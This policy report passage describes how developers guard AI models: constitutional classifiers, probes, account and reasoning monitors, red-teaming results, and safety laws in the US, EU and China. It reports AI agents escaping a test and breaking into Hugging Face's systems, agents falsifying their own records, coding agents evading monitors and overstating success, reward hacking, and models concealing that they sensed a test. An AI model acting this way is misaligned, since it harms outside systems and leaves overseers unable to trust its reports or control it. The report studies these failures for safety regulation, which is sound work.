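| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning | An alert | Software halts the task, or staff investigate |
| Account monitor | Many conversations from one user | A ranking of suspicious conversations or accounts | Staff investigate and may close the account |

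Developers use these safeguards against both misuse and misconduct. In misuse, a person tries to get a model's help with something harmful. In misconduct, the model itself does something nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task or breaking into a computer. The evidence on misuse is much better than on misconduct.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters against weapons misuse. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes example requests and answers for each category. The developers create more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreaks to them,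 then use the examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier. To cover a new danger, the developers can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed, but only because a software fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. A good classifier can therefore fail if a developer installs it badly.

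The prototype refused too often for commercial use, so Anthropic trained a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen in training, the model refused 14% of attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals of real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The bounty tested the prototype, while these figures come from its successor, so the 2025 results don't show that one system could be both as robust as the first and as practical as the second.

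Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They found attacks that worked because the output classifier saw the answer without the question, so they built a classifier that reads both together. It took 50% more compute to run, and they reduced the compute by adding a lighter check that screens traffic first. In the final version this check is a probe, which passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

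| Version | Extra computing, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They did find one serious weakness, defined as an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. The final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the version in the first row cost about as much as the 2025 system.

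The results in the last two rows are too close to show which version is more robust. The testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final version. Even if it had been no stronger than the previous version, they would have found at most one serious weakness about half the time. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

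### Filters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's biology filter also has two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one that uses more compute then judges only the biology conversations. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's biology filters made up for the refusals missing from the early version of the model.

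Google DeepMind has published more detailed error rates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks and compared them with full Gemini models that read the same prompts and judged whether they were harmful. The probe in the table is the one they selected for further tests.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
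|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the full models. It made fewer errors overall when Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of prompts for which the probe's classifications were least certain, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. Google has since put such probes into Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

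Cyberattacks are harder to filter than weapons questions because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Anthropic set the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block clearly malicious work, such as ransomware. The filters also block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts. A "safety margin" around these categories, wider than on earlier models, stops some requests that Anthropic would prefer to allow.

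An over-refusal rate for all traffic can hide this burden. If security professionals send 1% of a service's requests and the filter wrongly blocks 7% of those, these errors affect only 0.07% of all requests. A law that limits over-refusal should therefore require separate measurements for the professions most affected, such as security researchers and biologists.

### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a developer receives 1 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

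- Dangerous requests flagged: 10 × 95% = 9.5
- Harmless requests flagged: 999,990 × 0.1% ≈ 1,000

The filter raises about 105 false alarms for every real one. It still works if all it does is block answers, since it catches nearly all the dangerous requests and inconveniences a user once in a thousand requests.

The false alarms become a staffing problem when people have to check them, for example before closing an account or calling the police. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the day's flags take 84 hours, which is more than ten reviewers can do in an eight-hour day. A large company can hire enough reviewers, but a developer with 50 employees probably can't.

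A second automatic check can remove most of this work. If it forwards 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, the reviewers receive about 9 real alarms and 50 false ones, which take them five hours to review. The second check helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two classifiers, which is one reason they combined a probe with a classifier.

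Looking at accounts instead of single requests also helps. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 users who send 100 each. By chance, only one or two innocent users would receive three or more flags in a day, whereas someone who sent ten dangerous requests almost certainly would. In practice, more innocent users would reach three flags, because a virologist or security researcher may trigger the same filter repeatedly.

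### Monitoring accounts

Account monitors look for misuse that is hard to see in one request. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after it responds. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

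On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers depend heavily on the priority score. The comparison also does not measure how much misuse both systems miss. But Anthropic says that since June it has used the method to find large-scale misuse that it had not found with its other methods.

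Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic shared some of what it learned with authorities and other companies, which can help developers that have no investigators of their own. When Anthropic finds a recurring fault in the model in its reviews, it can also change the model's training or standing instructions.

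Account monitoring conflicts with privacy, because a developer needs records to find patterns and some business customers don't let it keep any. Anthropic began a public test of one possible solution in November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system detects misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

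### Can a small developer buy a filter?

A small developer can avoid the cost of building a filter by using a free one, such as Llama Guard, or paying another company to screen its traffic, though the quality may be lower. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability, so more powerful models should do it better. Google DeepMind's results only partly support this. Of the three models tested, the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, flagged a quarter of the harmless security questions, but the largest missed more plain attacks than the middle one. A developer would need to test a bought filter on its own traffic before relying on it.

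Probes are the cheapest method but the hardest to buy, because a probe has to be trained on the activations of the model it protects. An outside company could train one, but it would need access to the model's internals and would generally have to repeat the work for each new model.

Buying a filter doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, and somebody still has to review them. With 100,000 requests a day, the filter in the example would produce about 101 flags, enough to occupy one person full-time. That person would have to judge questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Several small developers could instead share a review centre with specialists in each field, and its staff might notice when the same person misuses more than one company's models. The developers would have to send the centre some of their users' conversations, so a law that encouraged such centres would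 also need rules on what the centres may keep.

### Catching a model's own misconduct

Misuse filters are poorly suited to catching misconduct by the model itself, because the user may have asked for something harmless. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Claude models also entered real computer systems without permission during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

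Minor misconduct is common enough that false alarms need not overwhelm reviewers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe cases of evading a monitor and of overstating success, each in about 2% of sessions. If 2% of sessions contained misconduct, about 95% of the alarms from a monitor as accurate as the filter in the earlier example would be correct. Actual monitors appear to be less precise. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that AI auditors caught about 98% of cheating in agents' records but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are also presumably much rarer than 2%, so false alarms would again overwhelm reviewers looking for them.

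Asking users to supervise each action doesn't work well either. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention. Anthropic therefore introduced a mode in which classifiers allow or block actions.

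Reasoning monitors may catch misconduct earlier, while an agent is still planning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The monitor was not running at the time, so this is the company's own estimate, which is weaker evidence than a test.

The agents had also looked for ways to alter their own records. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the incident and found that about 7% of the records it examined had false or altered passages. The changes were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. A monitor that relies on what agents write could be misled in the same way.

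### Why reasoning may become harder to read

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write down the steps that matter, and more capable models can do more of those steps internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Technical primer* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could get worse as AI develops.

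A badly designed law could speed this up. If regulators penalised a developer whenever its model's reasoning looked alarming, the developer would have a reason to train the model to make its reasoning look more innocent, whether or not the model's behaviour improved.

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by reading a model's activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. A closer reconstruction means the description carried more information about the activation. Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being tested but its output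 did not mention this. But the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods.

Probes can target particular kinds of misconduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get credit for a task, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

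These tools have become more practical as researchers have lowered their ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving immediate safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey says that tools for translating activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

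### Which of these safeguards are mature?

The five tests of maturity give very different results for misuse and misconduct.

| Safeguard | Measured by outsiders | Used by at least two developers | Cost known | Outsiders can check it | Transfers to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Misuse probes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Account monitors | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
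| Reasoning monitors for misconduct | Little | Partly | No | No | Unclear |
| Internal-signal monitors for misconduct | Little | No | No | No | Unclear |

Of these safeguards, misuse filters are the most ready to be required. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested versions of Anthropic's filters by attacking them, and FAR.AI found that layered defences at two companies withstood its attacks. The filters cost Anthropic little, though a smaller company may pay more per request. An inspector can test a finished product from outside but needs the developer's help to see which layer stopped an attack. Public documents can't replace that help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for instance, leaves out details that could help attackers or reveal company secrets.

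Probes for misuse are nearly as mature, but most of the measurements come from the companies that built them. Account monitors clearly find serious cases, but no one outside the companies has measured how many they miss, and their quality depends on the people who investigate. A law could reasonably require a developer to maintain some account monitoring without specifying how accurate it must be.

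Lawmakers could already require filters on hosted models capable enough to help with weapons or serious cyberattacks. A performance rule would let developers use classifiers, probes or both, provided they met limits on successful attacks and false alarms. Such a rule would not work for models with published weights, because the weights come without filters.

Requiring monitors to detect a set share of misconduct would be premature, because nobody knows how to measure that share for the rare cases that matter most. A rule could still require developers to run their existing monitors during dangerous tests, keep records that the tested model cannot alter, and report what they find. OpenAI says that if its existing monitor had been on in July, its staff would have had more than a day to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

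## Red-teaming: how it works and whether it is ready to be required

A developer can't tell how well its refusals and filters work until someone tries hard to get past them. Red-teamers do this so that the developer can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Red-teaming doesn't block harmful requests by itself, so its value depends on how hard the testers try and what the developer does with the results.

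### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a hosted model and hires an outside team to test its safeguards against biological misuse. The numbers in this example are invented.

The developer and the team first agree on a threat model, a description of the attacker they are worried about. They choose an attacker with a basic scientific education, an ordinary paid account and a few weeks to spare. They would need more time and more specialised testers to imitate a government laboratory.

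The red team gets an ordinary account, so it sees what an outside attacker would see. It also gets a version of the model without safeguards, to find out how much information the model could provide. If the developer also explained how its filters work, the team would find weaknesses faster, but the time it took would be a less reliable guide to how long an outside attacker would need.

Biologists on the team write 20 dangerous questions and judge the answers, while jailbreak specialists look for ways past the safeguards. Automated tools let them try far more variations than they could by hand. They have 200 working hours.

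The biologists grade each answer out of 100 for accuracy and detail. The model without safeguards averages 80. One jailbreak gets answers to all 20 questions, but they average only 30 because the technique also makes the model worse at biology. Another gets 18 answers that average 76. The second jailbreak is much more dangerous, although the first would seem more dangerous if the biologists only counted answers.

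The team reports both jailbreaks privately. The developer retrains its filters on many variations of each, since an attacker could easily reword a single blocked prompt. The team then repeats its attacks, tries new ones and checks that the retrained filters still allow ordinary biology questions.

Red-teaming exercises can move quickly. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours. OpenAI supplied updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra a week after SecureBio reported the missing refusals in that model.

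### Testing the model and testing its safeguards

If the team in the example had found no dangerous answers, that could have meant either that the safeguards worked or that the model didn't know the answers. Only a test without safeguards can show which is right. The difference matters for the next model, which may know more and have the same filters.

UK AISI ran a test of this kind on GPT-6 Astra before its release, turning off the model's cyber filters to see what it would attempt in simulated security tests (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The model made attacks outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This is evidence about the model's behaviour, but not about how often OpenAI's filters would have stopped such attacks.

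How capable a model appears in tests also depends on the testers' effort. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, better supporting software and tools raised a leading model's score on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A developer that tests with poor tools may wrongly conclude that its model is too weak to need strong safeguards.

These tests can cause harm. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. A law that made less experienced companies run such tests would also have to require secure conditions.

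### What UK AISI has found

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests, and does not apply FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Some models had become much harder to jailbreak, though. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to get the first to help with biological misuse in 10 minutes. Getting the second to do so took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI credits such progress to extra layers of safeguards and faster fixes, and expects that a novice would need far longer than the expert did.

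The 40-fold rise is weak evidence of a general trend because it comes from two models in one of the best-defended areas. UK AISI did not name the models, so they may come from different developers, which may explain part of the rise. The comparison also measured how often the models complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers.

Attackers have also improved since then. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that two models withstood every attack, but those attacks did not adapt to the models' responses, so AISI's experts might still have succeeded.

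The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time using prompt injection, which it describes as giving a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. The figure comes from developers' own reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the rate fell slightly over that period.

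Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 provides newer evidence. Participants succeeded in 2.8% of attempts. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

1 − 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 25%

The same calculation gives about 3% for the most resistant model and 70% for the least. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures. The fall from a half to a quarter also compares figures from different tests, so safeguards may not have improved that much.

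A safeguard that experts can break may still be worth having. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives society time to prepare. The delay is temporary because other developers can build equally capable models more cheaply each year. It ends sooner if a lagging developer releases one of these models without good safeguards.

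### Why results vary so much

The time it takes to break a model can depend as much on the type of harm tested as on the model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of UK AISI's red team, reports that the same model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harms. The table compares these times with the red team's other results.

| Model | Subject | Expert time to break |
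|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Model in the talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Same model in the talk | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

A team with only one hour would have missed three of these five jailbreaks, while a team with ten hours would probably have found them all. A developer's statement that its model "passed red-teaming" therefore means little unless the developer also reports how long the testers worked and what they worked on.

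Safeguards work better for some subjects than others, partly because developers often build a monitor for only one subject and partly because requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Even within one subject, AISI found that models sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak.

What red-teaming finds also depends on the testers' skill and access. In FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5, an expert's attack combinations worked far more often than random ones. Testers who can fine-tune a model, or reach it through a service that lacks some of the usual filters, may find weaknesses that ordinary users would not. Such testers can break open-weight models very quickly.

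More capable models are not reliably harder to break. Using results from a public contest, UK AISI found that a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It thinks the main cause is how much effort developers put into their defences. If so, lagging developers can improve by putting more effort into their defences, but they won't catch up simply by building more capable models.

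### Who allows outside testing now

The leading developers already let outsiders test some of their models before release. The AI Security Institute has announced partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft. By late October 2026, it had announced none with the other six developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, though those companies may use other testers. Anyone can attack a public model without the developer's help, as FAR.AI did with Grok, but by then customers are already using it.

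Bug bounties, which pay members of the public to report weaknesses, reach a wider range of attackers. Anthropic ran one for its classifiers. Gray Swan's contests cover models from many companies, so a small developer doesn't have to organise its own.

Red-teaming results are published unevenly. Anthropic has reported how many hours its red-teamers worked and what they found, and SecureBio published the gap it found in GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that the institute had previously shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies. AISI's published comparisons leave out the models' names, so customers can't tell whether they are using the model that took 10 minutes to jailbreak or the one that took seven hours.

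Voluntary access can also disappear at short notice. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked the two companies not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, which all launched on 22 September. By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

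UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of British MPs, made the same criticism in November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee also found that the UK has no independent verification of companies' safety claims and does not require evidence of safety before release.

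### Writing a duty that a weak test can't satisfy

If a law simply told developers to red-team their models, a laggard could comply without making anyone safer. It could have two junior employees spend an afternoon asking the model biology questions, keep the results secret and release the model unchanged.

The law would have to set a minimum amount of work for each subject, or developers could choose the one they defend best. It should also require testers to try publicly known jailbreaks, since these are the easiest for an attacker to use. If the minimum were 200 expert hours on each of five subjects, at an assumed $200 an hour, testing each major release would cost $200,000. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one that releases several models a year might not. The regulator could require fewer hours for less capable models.

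At least some testers should come from outside the company. A testing firm that depends on a developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should approve or assign the testers. The testers would need access to both the finished product and a version without filters.

The developer should have to publish who tested the model, for how long, with what access, and how many serious weaknesses were found and repaired. The attack methods should go only to the developer and the regulator. Publication would let customers compare developers and see when testing was cursory.

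The law should also require developers to repair weaknesses by a deadline and test the repairs. It can't reasonably require that a model have no weaknesses left, because UK AISI's record suggests that hardly any model would qualify. Such a rule would also give developers a strong reason to look for testers who find nothing.

### Requiring the practice without a pass mark

Red-teaming does fairly well on the five tests of maturity. Several leading developers use it, and outsiders have shown that it finds real problems. UK AISI reports that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. There is less evidence on how much harder a model is to break after its developer has repaired it. The cost is easy to estimate from the hours worked, and an outside tester can confirm that the work took place. The method also transfers well between developers, since FAR.AI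 used the same attacks on four companies' models. However, a wide mandate could require more skilled testers than are available.

Lawmakers could therefore require red-teaming now, on the conditions above. A pass mark, such as a rule that a model must withstand 20 hours of expert attack, is much harder to justify. Nobody has shown how many hours would keep the risk acceptably low. The same number would mean different things in biology, where experts already need hours, and in subjects where they may need only minutes. A clean result shows only that particular testers found nothing in the time they had.

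Shared red-teaming methods are still at an early stage. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that an international network of government testing bodies completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described practices that could later inform formal standards, but said AISI was not seeking to impose requirements. In December, Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that tests whether models' refusals hold under common attacks and whether the models still answer harmless requests.

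A regulator can already require developers to withstand a fixed set of common attacks, like FAR.AI's, as a low minimum, because at least two developers do. A pass mark for expert red-teaming will probably be possible first in biology, where developers have invested most and testers have the most experience. If the law made developers report expert hours in a standard form, a regulator could compare the figures after a year or two and base the pass mark on what the best performers achieve.

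## Which laws already require safeguards, and how far they reach

An AI safety law can require a developer to publish a safety policy, follow the policy it has written, run a particular safeguard, or reach an adequate level of safety. The table sorts the main laws, as they stood in December 2026, by their most demanding requirement.

| Law | What it compels | Who it covers | Start date | Maximum penalty |
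|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Following one's own policy | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Following one's own policy | Same as California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Following one's own policy, with a yearly audit | Same as California | January 2027; policy and audit from January 2028 | Same as New York |
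| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Reaching an adequate level of safety | Mainly models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's security standard for generative AI | Running a named safeguard | Services offered to the public in China | November 2025 | Regulators can refuse to register the service |
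| California SB 243 | Running a named safeguard | Operators of companion chatbots | January 2026 | Users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The thresholds in the third column are measured in arithmetic operations used to train a model. All of these laws require more than publication, but the state laws require little more from smaller companies. A developer above the computing threshold with revenue of $500 million or less must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework.

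### Three state laws that enforce a developer's own promises

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

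The legislature noted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported enough. SB 53 therefore requires every large developer to have a framework, as the leaders already do, but lets each one decide which safeguards to put in it.

Suppose one developer promises 200 hours of outside red-teaming before each release and does 150, while another promises only to "consider" red-teaming and does none. Only the first has broken SB 53, even though its practice is safer. A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the second developer can't claim to have tested its model thoroughly, but it can openly publish a policy that commits it to little.

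New York's RAISE Act is similar. It requires a developer to describe its practices "in detail" and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new state office. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). That would probably take a new law. The final text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), lets the office write rules to carry out the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements, but does not expressly allow it to require new safeguards.

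Illinois goes further by requiring a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

The penalties are modest. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company these laws treat as large, though a company could be fined several times. Only the state can bring a case under the New York and Illinois laws.

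The computing threshold also limits how many laggards the laws reach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so there may be more. xAI made two of the three, so the laws cover at least one clear laggard. But a company that builds a strong model cheaply through distillation could stay below the threshold. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, but legislators removed that provision.

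### Does any US law require adequate safeguards?

None of the three state laws on catastrophic risk requires an AI developer to have adequate safeguards, although New York nearly passed such a requirement. The version that its legislature approved in June 2025 would have required safeguards to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). It would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed such a risk. The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, contains neither provision. It requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but doesn't define what is adequate.

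CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those that mirror what the industry already does have become law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This is a good argument against a statute that requires a particular filter, but a weaker one against New York's abandoned ban, which specified no technique and could have become stricter as safeguards improved. The ban's main drawback was that developers would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable.

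California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing whether older, more general laws fill the gap. On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, which roughly means interfering with a right that the whole public shares, such as safety. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

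Bonta had opened a formal investigation in August into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI already had a monitor but was not running it during the break-in. The lawsuit is an unusual test of the idea behind a diffusion mandate because the missing safeguard was the defendant's own. If Bonta wins, developers in California may have to use adequate safeguards without any new statute. They would learn what counts as adequate from individual judgments, usually after someone had been harmed.

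### The EU's moving standard

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to keep up with the leaders on safeguards. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models start at a tenth of the American computing threshold, and the European AI Office, which supervises these models, can extend the rules to models below that level. CSIS counts about 15 known models between the two thresholds. Developers of covered models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents.

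These duties are broad, so the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains how to meet them. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. If the leading developers adopt better filters, the state of the art should rise, and the AI Office should then expect more of everyone else. This would work like the American air pollution rule based on the best performers, except that nobody calculates a numerical limit. A developer therefore can't be sure what the minimum is, and the AI Office would have to argue for one in each case.

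The Code also gives more detail than the state laws about how to test. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that under the Code, evaluators should have adequate access to a model, including versions with minimal safeguards where these exist. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days. Developers should also normally hire independent outside evaluators for each new model.

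A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, including its safeguards, and show that the new model is not more dangerous in the relevant respects. Most developers can make this comparison only with their own earlier models or with open-weight ones, because they know too little about their rivals' closed models. The exemption mainly saves work on minor updates. It would do more to spread safeguards if the AI Office named a leading developer's well-protected model as the reference and helped lagging developers compare their own models with it.

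OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. The Commission's initial list of signatories in August 2025 included no Chinese developers. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must show by other adequate means that it complies. According to official guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, it could compare its measures with the Code's, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

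Signing the Code does not prove that a company has caught up. Mistral still got an F for its safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. But under the Code, developers send their frameworks to the AI Office, so Mistral may have done work that the public can't see.

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of revenue, so a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times the largest fine for a single violation in New York. After four months, it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will interpret "state of the art". FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 would be relevant evidence in a case about that standard.

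### China's numerical test for refusals

China already has a working mandate for refusal training. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before launching a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By March 2025, the country's internet regulator had registered 346 services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessments should cover. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignores it risks being refused registration.

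Under the standard, a provider keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

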